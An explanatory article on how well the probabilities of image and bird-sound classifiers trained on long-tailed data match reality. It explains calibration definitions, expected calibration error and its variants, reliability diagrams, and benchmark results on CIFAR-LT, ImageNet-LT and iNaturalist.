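# Calibration of classifiers trained on long-tailed data, and what expected calibration error shows

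## What are calibration and long-tailed data?

A classifier assigns inputs, such as photographs or patient records, to classes, and most classifiers give a probability for each class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct. In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have few. Such data are common, and classifiers trained on them often give probabilities that are too high or too low, by different amounts for common and rare classes.

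To monitor birds by sound, ecologists leave recorders in a habitat and use a neural network to search the recordings for the calls of known species. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, examined four such networks, one with almost 15,000 classes. They point out that species occurrences follow a long tail, and that the rare species are of greatest concern to conservation. Suppose a network gives a probability of 90% that a recording contains a rare warbler. The warbler is either on the recording or not, so this one recording can't confirm or refute the 90%. The figure has meaning only over many recordings. Among those to which the network gives 90%, about nine in ten should contain the bird.

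Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way long before machine learning existed. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain fell on 8 (53%) of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%. Those forecasts look slightly too low, but with only 15 cases, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The same problem arises with rare birds, because there are few predictions of them.

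Definitions of calibration also differ in which recordings make up the long run. One includes every recording on which the classifier gave 90% to any species, and another includes only those on which it gave 90% to this warbler. A classifier can satisfy one definition and fail the other.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over all *K* classes:

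$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The class with the largest probability is the predicted class, and its probability is the confidence of the prediction. (The bird networks differ in one detail. Several species can call at once, so each logit goes through a function of its own and the probabilities need not sum to one.)

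Softmax ensures that the outputs are positive and add up to one, but not that predictions with a confidence of 0.91 are correct 91% of the time. Doubling the three logits to 8, 2 and 2 doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the confidence to 99.5%. If the same happened on every input, confidence would rise while accuracy stayed the same. A classifier is overconfident on a group of predictions if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy on that group, and underconfident if it is lower.

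Ecologists, regulators and land managers use such probabilities to decide when to rely on a classifier and when to call in an expert. Schwinger and colleagues warn that overconfidence can keep a doubtful recording from human review. According to *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, doctors treating peritonitis in dialysis patients could remove the catheter needlessly if the predicted risk of treatment failure is 60% when the true risk is 30%, and could delay an essential intervention if the predicted risk is 20% when the true risk is 50%.

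### Calibration of the predicted class and of every class

The definition most common in machine learning looks only at the predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. This is confidence calibration. No finite test set can settle whether the equation holds exactly, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share a value; expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure, therefore groups predictions with similar confidence.

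Class-wise calibration asks more. It takes each class *i* in turn, whether or not it is the predicted one, and requires that among all inputs to which the classifier gives probability *s* for class *i*, a share *s* belongs to class *i*:

$$P(Y = i \mid S_i = s) = s \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every } s.$$

An invented example with three species shows how far apart the definitions can lie. The classifier produces only two different outputs over 100 recordings, each containing one bird:

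| Probabilities for sparrow, finch, warbler | Recordings | True sparrows | True finches | True warblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 90 | 84 | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Every prediction has a confidence of 90%, and 84 + 6 = 90 of the 100 are right, so confidence calibration holds exactly. But when the classifier predicts a warbler at 90%, it is right only 6 times in 10. The sparrow predictions, right 93% of the time, hide this because there are nine times as many of them. Someone who looks for warblers and trusts the 90% will be badly misled by a classifier with no calibration error in the usual sense. (The table groups recordings by predicted species. Grouping them by true species would give other figures: all six real warblers received the right label.)

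Class-wise calibration exposes the problem because errors in different classes can no longer cancel, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Errors within one class still can. The finch in the example receives a probability of 0.1 on every recording and is present on 10 of 100, so it appears perfectly calibrated, but it is present on 4 of the 10 recordings with a warbler prediction. Multiclass calibration rules out such errors by requiring the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies. Among all inputs with the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), for example, the three classes must occur in those proportions. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) constructed a three-class case that passes both weaker tests but fails this one. For one of its six outputs, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6),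 the true frequencies are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

The probabilities a classifier gives to classes other than the predicted one can matter a good deal. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, consider a network that grades tumours from 1 to 4. The outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both predict grade 1 with confidence 0.5. But the probability of a grade 3 or 4 tumour, which may call for more aggressive treatment, is 0.2 in the first output and 0.4 in the second.

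Multiclass calibration is the strongest of the three definitions because it implies the other two. Class-wise calibration does not always imply confidence calibration, so ranking it as the stronger of the two, as textbooks such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) tend to do, is only a rule of thumb. Silva Filho and colleagues give a case of 40 examples in which every class is calibrated by itself, but only 7 of the 20 predictions made at a confidence of 0.4 are right, when 8 should be. They call such cases rare.

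### Calibration is not accuracy

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a classifier ignores the sound and gives every recording 84% sparrow, 10% finch and 6% warbler, the shares of the three species in the example above. It always predicts a sparrow with 84% confidence, and is right on 84 recordings out of 100. It meets all three definitions of calibration but will never identify a warbler. Widmann and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives every patient the overall proportion of each tumour grade. Such a classifier is especially misleading on long-tailed data, because always guessing a dominant class also gives fairly high accuracy.

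The classifier in the table is plainly better than the constant guess. It is right 90 times and detects all six warblers, though its 90% for a warbler is too high. The Brier score ranks the two correctly because it reflects both calibration and how well a classifier separates the classes. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over examples, and lower is better. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how it splits into calibration loss and refinement loss, which comes from giving identical probabilities to examples of different classes. The classifier in the table scores 0.18, of which 0.02 is calibration loss, while the constant guess scores 0.28, all of it refinement loss. Adjusting probabilities after training can remove calibration loss, but it can't make the constant guess distinguish a warbler from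 a sparrow.

A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Both were trained on balanced data, so overconfidence can occur without a long tail.

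### Head, tail and the standard benchmarks

Data from nature can be long-tailed without anyone constructing them that way. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) found long tails in birders' photographs from around the world, in the street trees of Pasadena and in the plants and animals that amateur naturalists upload to iNaturalist. These tails arise partly because some species are more abundant than others, and partly because some are easier to photograph, as Song and Belongie (2018) remark in *Introducing the iNaturalist 2018 Challenge*.

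Classes with many training examples are called head classes, and classes with few are called tail classes. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) defines the imbalance factor as the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest. The factor is 1.78 for the ordinary ImageNet collection of photographs, which is close to balanced, and 500 for iNaturalist 2018. It measures how unequal the class sizes are, not how few examples the smallest class has. At a factor of 100, the smallest class has 5 images in the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 but 50 in the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, because the original CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each.

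Three benchmarks recur in this research, and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still relies on them:

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance factor | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (at factor 100) | 100 | about 11,000 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 |
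| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 3 |

CIFAR-100-LT is an artificially imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images in every class. Cui and colleagues removed images so that class sizes fall exponentially, with class *i*, counting from zero, keeping $500\,\mu^i$ images. For an imbalance factor of 100, $\mu$ is about 0.955, so each class is about 4.5% smaller than the one before it. The same method can produce milder imbalances. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) used factors of 100, 50 and 10.

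ImageNet-LT is artificial too. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) created it for *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* by drawing a subset of ImageNet whose class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of long tails. Only iNaturalist 2018 has a tail that arose from the way people collected the pictures. Its classes are also hard to tell apart because they are species rather than broad categories, so a poor result may not come from the imbalance alone.

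Liu and colleagues also introduced the usual way of breaking down results, into classes with more than 100 training images (many-shot), 20 to 100 (medium-shot) and fewer than 20 (few-shot). Later papers, such as *LIFT+* (2025), keep the thresholds and often call the groups head, medium and tail. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) reports 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT. The exponential curve for CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 gives 35, 35 and 30. The thresholds are absolute numbers, so what "tail" means varies between datasets. CIFAR-10-LT at factor 100, for example, has no tail by this rule because none of its classes has fewer than 20 images.

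### Balanced and natural test sets

All three benchmarks train on a skewed class mix, meaning the share of each class in the data, and test on a balanced one. The 30 tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT supply about 3% of the training images and 30% of the test images. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023), ImageNet-LT uses a balanced test set to give head and tail classes the same weight in the accuracy. Balanced test sets work well for comparing methods, but less well for studying individual classes. iNaturalist has three test images per species, so accuracy on one species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, which is far too coarse to check a probability against.

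Researchers usually test medical risk models on the natural mix of patients, as they arrive. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* used a Vietnamese cohort, and 13 patients in the test set (9.1%) died. A test set with equal numbers of deaths and survivors would give both outcomes equal weight, but it would not resemble a real hospital ward, and doctors need risk estimates that are accurate for the patients there.

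Label shift is a change in the class mix while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) describe the step from long-tailed training to a balanced test as label shift in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*. A classifier's calibration depends on the class mix, because the probability in the definition of Guo and colleagues is taken over inputs and classes together. The constant guess of 84% sparrow is perfectly calibrated on the recordings it came from, but on a test set with equal numbers of sparrows, finches and warblers it would be right one time in three, still with 84% confidence.

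## How is expected calibration error computed?

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy among predictions of similar confidence, then averages the differences. The calculation needs a trained classifier and a test set with known labels, and it takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on all *n* test examples. For each one, record the confidence and whether the predicted class is right.
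2. Sort the predictions into *M* bins by confidence. With ten bins of equal width, one bin holds confidences above 0.8 and up to 0.9, the next those above 0.9 and up to 1.
3. In each bin, find the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence.
4. Average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

Guo and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

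where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, $|B_m|$ is their number, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three of the ten bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (0.6 to 0.7) | 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
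| Two (0.8 to 0.9) | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| Three (0.9 to 1) | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.030 + 0.049 = 0.089, or 8.9%. Bin three has the smallest gap but contributes more than half of the total because it holds 70% of the predictions. The share of predictions in each bin depends on the test set, so a balanced and a natural test set can give the same classifier different ECEs even if the gap in every bin stays the same.

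### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. The example gives points at (0.65, 0.55), (0.85, 0.70) and (0.97, 0.90), all below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident in every bin. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence. If 75 of the 100 predictions in bin one were right instead of 55, its point would move from 10 percentage points below the diagonal to 10 above it. The ECE would still be 8.9%, because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence.

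Lane advises plotting each point at the mean confidence of its bin, not at the bin's centre. The gap in bin three is 7 percentage points, but it would look like 5 if the point were plotted at the bin's centre, 0.95. Lane also adds error bars. The standard error of the accuracy is about 5 percentage points in bin one, which has 100 predictions, and about 1 in bin three, which has 700. The 7-point gap in bin three is therefore much better established than the 10-point gap in bin one.

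Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, and they drew a histogram of the confidences above it. Without the histogram, two diagrams can look alike even when the calibration errors are far apart. Schwinger and colleagues found that one of their bird-sound networks had very similar curves for two collections of recordings, but its ECE was 16.1% on one and 1.9% on the other, because the predictions were spread very unevenly over the bins.

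### Signed scores

Overconfidence and underconfidence have different practical consequences. A common safeguard sends predictions below a confidence threshold to a human expert. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, point out that an underconfident classifier sends experts many correct predictions they didn't need to check. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, consider overconfidence more dangerous, for instance when a classifier judges whether a plane can land safely.

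Ao and colleagues keep the direction by dropping the absolute value. Their miscalibration score is

$$\mathrm{MCS}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr),$$

which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. (The expected signed calibration error, which Sumler and colleagues use, subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its signs are the other way round.) In the original example the score is +8.9%. In the altered one, with 75 right in bin one, it is −0.010 + 0.030 + 0.049 = 0.069, or +6.9%. The bins make no difference to this score. Their weighted sums add up to the mean confidence of all predictions minus the overall accuracy, however many bins there are.

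Opposite errors can therefore cancel in the miscalibration score, so Schwinger and colleagues report two further scores. The overconfidence score adds up the errors only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and the underconfidence score only in bins where accuracy exceeds confidence. The altered example has 7.9% overconfidence and 1.0% underconfidence. The sum of the two scores is the ECE, and overconfidence minus underconfidence is the miscalibration score. On one collection of recordings, the network BirdMAE had an ECE of 22.1%, but its miscalibration score was only −2.7% because its 9.7% overconfidence and 12.4% underconfidence largely cancelled.

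"Overconfident" can also have two meanings when a probability refers to one particular class. Suppose a network gives a warbler a probability of 10% on many recordings, and the bird is on 5% of them. Schwinger and colleagues count this as overconfidence because the probability is higher than the frequency. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome the classifier favours, which here is "no warbler". That outcome has a probability of 90% and is right 95% of the time, so the same predictions would count as underconfident. The choice of definition matters a great deal for rare species, because most of their probabilities are low.

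### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the very large sets of forecasts that meteorologists could then evaluate. From such US results, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. NOAA's web tool *Probability Verification* draws the diagram with bins 10% wide and a diagonal labelled "Perfect Reliability". Machine-learning researchers also adopted the diagram. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who found that neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks.

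Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, summarized the diagram with two numbers, ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. They computed both over ten bins to test histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. In one simulation, a classifier with 99% accuracy had an ECE of 14%, which histogram binning reduced to 1%. They repeated the definitions a year later in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which later work usually cites as the origin of ECE.

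Their classifiers had two classes, and their ECE compares the predicted probability of the positive class with how often that class occurs. Guo and colleagues (2017) instead compared the confidence in the predicted class with accuracy, which works for any number of classes. The two versions can give different values even with two classes. Suppose half of a set of forecasts give a 20% chance of rain and half give 80%, and it rains after 30% of the low forecasts and 90% of the high ones. The original ECE is 10%. In the newer version, a 20% chance of rain becomes a prediction of "dry" at 80% confidence, which is right 70% of the time. These predictions share a bin with the 80% rain forecasts, which are right 90% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time, which matches their confidence, so the ECE is zero.

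Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and found an ECE between 4% and 10% for most of the networks and datasets they tried. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 16.5% for their 110-layer network and 4.9% for an older 5-layer one. Their paper made ECE the usual measure for neural networks and prompted a search for alternatives. Lane reviews 82 calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have proposed about ten new ones every year since that paper.

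### Bins and gaps

An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing how the predictions were binned. Suppose the 700 predictions in bin three consist of 350 at a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 350 at 0.99, all of them right. With twenty bins instead of ten, the two groups fall into separate bins. The first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second is underconfident by 1 point. These gaps no longer offset each other, so the ECE rises from 8.9% to 9.6%. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, but going from 10 to 15 bins also moves existing boundaries, so the ECE can rise or fall. More bins also leave fewer predictions in each, which makes the accuracies noisier. Lane cites an experiment in which cross-validation on 5,000 predictions selected 14 bins, close to the customary 10 or 15.

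A tiny change in confidence can move a prediction across a bin boundary and make the ECE jump. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn that an error of zero with one set of bins doesn't guarantee a small error with another. This is a particular risk for recalibration methods that fit probabilities to bins, because they can learn the bins instead of the true frequencies.

Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions. In the example, ten equal-count bins would hold 100 predictions each, and seven of them would lie between 0.9 and 1, where equal-width binning has just one. Equal-count binning avoids nearly empty bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 equal-count bins because, with unequal class sizes, its equal-width bins at high confidence could be empty. But where predictions are sparse, a single equal-count bin may cover a wide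 range of confidences and hide differences within it. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* reports both the usual ECE and adaptive calibration error, the common name for a version with equal-count bins.

Researchers can also square the gaps before averaging them and take the square root of the result, which gives large gaps more influence. The example then scores 9.4% instead of 8.9%. The maximum calibration error goes further and counts only the largest gap, which is 15%, in bin two. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters most. But a single prediction can change it a lot. If the classifier made one more prediction, at a confidence of 0.45, and got it wrong, the maximum calibration error would rise to 45%, while the ECE would stay at 8.9%.

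### Class-wise ECE

Class-wise ECE measures how far a classifier is from class-wise calibration. For each class *k*, it sorts all *n* examples by the probability they receive for *k*, compares that probability with how often *k* occurs in each bin, and averages the results over the *K* classes:

$$\text{class-wise ECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k})-\mathrm{conf}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|.$$

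Here $B_{m,k}$ is the set of examples whose predicted probability for class *k* falls in bin *m*, $\mathrm{freq}_k$ is the share of them that belong to class *k*, and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ is their mean predicted probability for class *k*.

The earlier classifier of sparrows, finches and warblers had an ordinary ECE of zero. It gave 90 of the 100 recordings a 90% probability of a sparrow, and 84 of them (93.3%) contained one, which contributes 0.9 × 3.3 = 3 points. It gave the other 10 recordings a 90% probability of a warbler, and 6 contained one, which contributes 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. The finch contributes nothing, so class-wise ECE is (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2%. The 30-point gap for warblers has shrunk to a small number, and with many classes it can shrink much further.

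The average in the formula gives every class equal weight, whether rare or common. Schwinger and colleagues instead weight each species by how often it occurs in the recordings, so common species dominate the result.

Ao and colleagues use the name "class-wise ECE" for a different calculation. They split the test set by true class and compute ordinary ECE on each part. The average of these, weighted by class size, is the weighted subset ECE. In the bird example, all 84 true sparrows and all 6 true warblers received the right label at 90% confidence, a gap of 10 points. All 10 finches received a wrong label at 90% confidence, a gap of 90 points. The weighted subset ECE is therefore 18%. Lane's review lists this measure as class-wise ECE weighted by class size, but that calculation would give only 2.7% here. On ImageNet, Ao and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.2% and a weighted subset ECE of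 13.4% for the same network.

Splitting by true class instead of predicted class can reverse the direction of the error. The classifier is underconfident by 10 points on recordings that contain a warbler, but overconfident by 30 points on recordings where it predicts one. A claim that a classifier is overconfident on rare classes therefore means little unless we know whether the examples were grouped by true or predicted class.

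### The estimate and the true calibration error

All these calculations use a finite test set to estimate a property of the classifier over all the inputs it could meet. For the predicted class, the true calibration error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid \hat{P})-\hat{P}\,\bigr|\,\Bigr],$$

the average distance between the confidence $\hat{P}$ and the exact accuracy at that confidence. Bins replace that exact accuracy with the average over a range of confidences. Some authors therefore read the E in ECE as "estimated" or "empirical", as Lane notes. The estimate can be too low, because opposite errors offset each other within a bin, or too high, because chance alone produces gaps even for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

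Berta and colleagues estimate the true calibration error without bins. Their method, V-ECE, fits a recalibration function on part of the test data and measures how much it improves the predictions on the rest. They define improvement so that the best possible function would improve the predictions by exactly the true calibration error. Any other function improves them by less, so on average the estimate doesn't exceed the true error.

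To test the method against a known true error, they fitted a model to the outputs of real classifiers, treated its probabilities as the true frequencies, and drew new labels from them. On two-class tasks, ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE, so simple binning can work well there. With more classes, they estimated the error in the whole list of probabilities, which is impractical to bin. V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods tested, but its typical estimate was only 72% of the true error.

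## How much worse is calibration after training on long-tailed data?

On three standard image benchmarks, ECE was three to five times as high after training on long-tailed data as after training on the original data. Zhong and colleagues measured this in networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and no rebalancing. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, averaged over the training images. Every image counts equally, so a head class with 500 images contributes 100 times as many terms as a tail class with 5.

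The CIFAR experiments used a 32-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet experiments used a 50-layer one. All test sets were balanced, and ECE was computed with 15 bins. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results appear in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition (Supplementary Material)*.

| Training data | Training images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 93.2% | 3.87% |
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 100) | about 12,400 | 72.3% | 20.1% |
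| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 70.7% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | about 10,850 | 39.0% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 76.1% | 3.73% |
| ImageNet-LT | 115,846 | 45.8% | 13.7% |

Random variation in the test sets can't explain increases of 10 to 26 percentage points. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of the accuracy is at most half a percentage point.

These classifiers err toward overconfidence. In *Towards Effective Collaborative Learning in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2023) drew reliability diagrams for five 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet-LT, one with plain cross-entropy and four with methods designed for long-tailed data. All five were overconfident, and the plain one was the worst. Larger networks didn't improve calibration. When Zhong and colleagues went from 50 to 152 layers on ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose from 45.7%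 to 48.7%, but ECE also rose, from 13.7% to 14.5%.

### How repeatable are the figures?

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues later trained plain 32-layer networks on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 and measured an ECE of 32.0% ± 0.4 over five runs. That is about 6 points below the 38.1% that Zhong and colleagues reported, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. The accuracies were almost identical, at 38.8% and 39.0%, so the two sets of networks differed in how confident they were.

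Differences in training may be the reason. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues used a cosine classifier, which scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the class's weights, multiplied by 32, so no logit can exceed 32 however long training continues. They also used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Either choice could limit confidence, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The two groups' results are much closer on CIFAR-10-LT, with ECEs of 19.1% ± 0.9 and 20.1%.

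Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, measured an ECE of 21.8% on CIFAR-10-LT at factor 100 and 10.2% on a resampled version of ImageNet-LT. On CIFAR-100-LT at factor 10, ECE was 16.0% for DenseNet-40, 20.4% for ResNet-32 and 27.9% for VGG-19, a difference of 12 points from the choice of network alone. A large increase in ECE is well established on these benchmarks, but a figure such as 38.1% applies only to one network trained in one way.

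### Growth with the imbalance factor

Chen and Su also varied the imbalance factor while keeping the architecture the same. They used CIFAR-10-LT and MNIST-LT, a long-tailed version of a collection of handwritten digits. They set aside 20% of the CIFAR-10-LT images for recalibration, which leaves the following approximate training-set sizes:

| Imbalance factor | CIFAR-10-LT training images | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on MNIST |
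|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,300 | 8.39% | 0.56% |
| 50 | 11,200 | 17.36% | 1.12% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 21.79% | 2.52% |

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the imbalance factor between 10 and 100 added about four points of ECE. On MNIST, ECE also grew, but at factor 100 it was still lower than Zhong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 without any imbalance. The imbalance factor alone is therefore a poor predictor of ECE. Digits are much easier to recognize than photographs, and a few examples of a rare digit may be enough to learn it.

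On CIFAR-10, ECE rises by almost as much as accuracy falls. Plain networks trained by Sanchez Aimar and colleagues were 87.2% accurate at an imbalance factor of 10, 77.3% at 50 and 71.3% at 100. Accuracy therefore fell by 15.9 points from factor 10 to factor 100, while ECE rose by 13.4 points in Chen and Su's separate experiment. If the two sets of networks are comparable, average confidence hardly changed even though the networks made many more mistakes.

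Altering the test images can raise ECE more than increasing the imbalance of the training set. Chen and Su tested the same networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs for the same ten classes, and on artificially altered versions of it. At an imbalance factor of 10, ECE was 13.8% on the new photographs and 48.3% on the altered ones. At a factor of 100, it was 29.0% and 58.2%.

### Training-set size, accuracy and class mix

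These experiments don't isolate the effect of imbalance, because three other things change with it.

Making a training set long-tailed usually shrinks it. CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 has only 22% of the images in CIFAR-100, and ImageNet-LT has about 9% of those in ImageNet. Chen and Su's training sets also shrink as the imbalance factor grows. In *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?* (2021), one balanced training set has 226 chest X-rays with tuberculosis and 226 without. The most imbalanced version keeps all 226 normal X-rays but only 45 with tuberculosis, so the total falls from 452 to 271. A network can memorize a small training set more easily than a large one, which could make it overconfident even if every class were the same size.

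Accuracy falls as well, which leaves more room for overconfidence. A classifier with 93.2% accuracy can't have an average confidence more than 6.8 points above its accuracy, because confidence can't exceed 100%. At 72.3% accuracy, the limit is 27.7 points. An increase in ECE from 3.87% to 20.1% therefore partly reflects the higher limit.

One way to allow for this is to ask what ECE would have been if it had grown only in proportion to the error rate. The results of Zhong and colleagues give:

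| Benchmark | Error rate, original to long-tailed | ECE if proportional to errors | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8% to 27.7% | 15.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.3% to 61.0% | 25.4% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.9% to 54.2% | 8.5% | 13.7% |

By this rough yardstick, the additional mistakes account for between half and three quarters of the increase. The rest arises because the networks' confidence became a worse guide to their mistakes. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence on CIFAR-100 fell only from 82.9% to 77.1% while accuracy fell from 70.7% to 39.0%. But proportional growth is only a convention. Lower accuracy may also be one way imbalance harms calibration, in which case removing its effect entirely would understate the harm.

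Finally, the long-tailed networks face label shift on the balanced test sets, which the networks trained on the original data don't. Label shift can greatly affect accuracy. In results listed by Sanchez Aimar and colleagues, a plain network trained on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 had an accuracy of 63.3% on a test set with a similar long tail, 41.4% on a balanced one and 17.5% on one where the rare classes had become the common ones.

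### Controls for size and class mix

Training on a balanced set of the same size would separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having fewer images. For CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100, this means training a network on about 108 images per class and testing it on the usual balanced test set. If its ECE were close to 38%, the smaller training set would explain most of the increase. If it stayed near 12%, the cause would have to be the imbalance or the mismatch with the test set.

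Testing the long-tailed network on new images with the same class proportions as the training set would show how much the mismatch with the balanced test set matters. Chen and Su made a similar comparison using reliability diagrams for their long-tailed validation set and the balanced test set, and the network was more overconfident on the balanced set. Part of the ECE in the benchmark results therefore comes from the choice of test set, although a long-tailed validation set has very few images of the rarest classes.

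*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023) has the experiment closest to the equal-size control. It trained networks on balanced and heavy-tailed data over a range of training-set sizes and tested them on the standard test sets. In the heavy-tailed data, three classes shared 90% of the examples and the rest shared 10%, which gives an imbalance factor of 21 with ten classes and 291 with a hundred.

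They plotted ECE but tabulated a different measure, the gap between a classifier's average cross-entropy and the cross-entropy its own probabilities would lead one to expect. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives 90% to its predicted class. If it is right 90% of the time, its average cross-entropy is 0.33, exactly as expected. If it is right only 70% of the time, the average is 0.76, a gap of about 0.44. A perfectly calibrated classifier has no gap. For plain cross-entropy training, the averages over all training-set sizes were:

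| Dataset | Accuracy, balanced training | Accuracy, heavy-tailed training | Gap, balanced training | Gap, heavy-tailed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.3% | 78.2% | 0.189 | 0.723 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.455 | 1.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% | 30.2% | 0.330 | 1.845 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.7% | 2.7% | 0.708 | 2.638 |

The gap was two to six times as large after heavy-tailed training. Low accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. The networks trained on balanced CIFAR-10 were less accurate than those trained on heavy-tailed FashionMNIST, but their gap was less than a third as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets and architectures differ.

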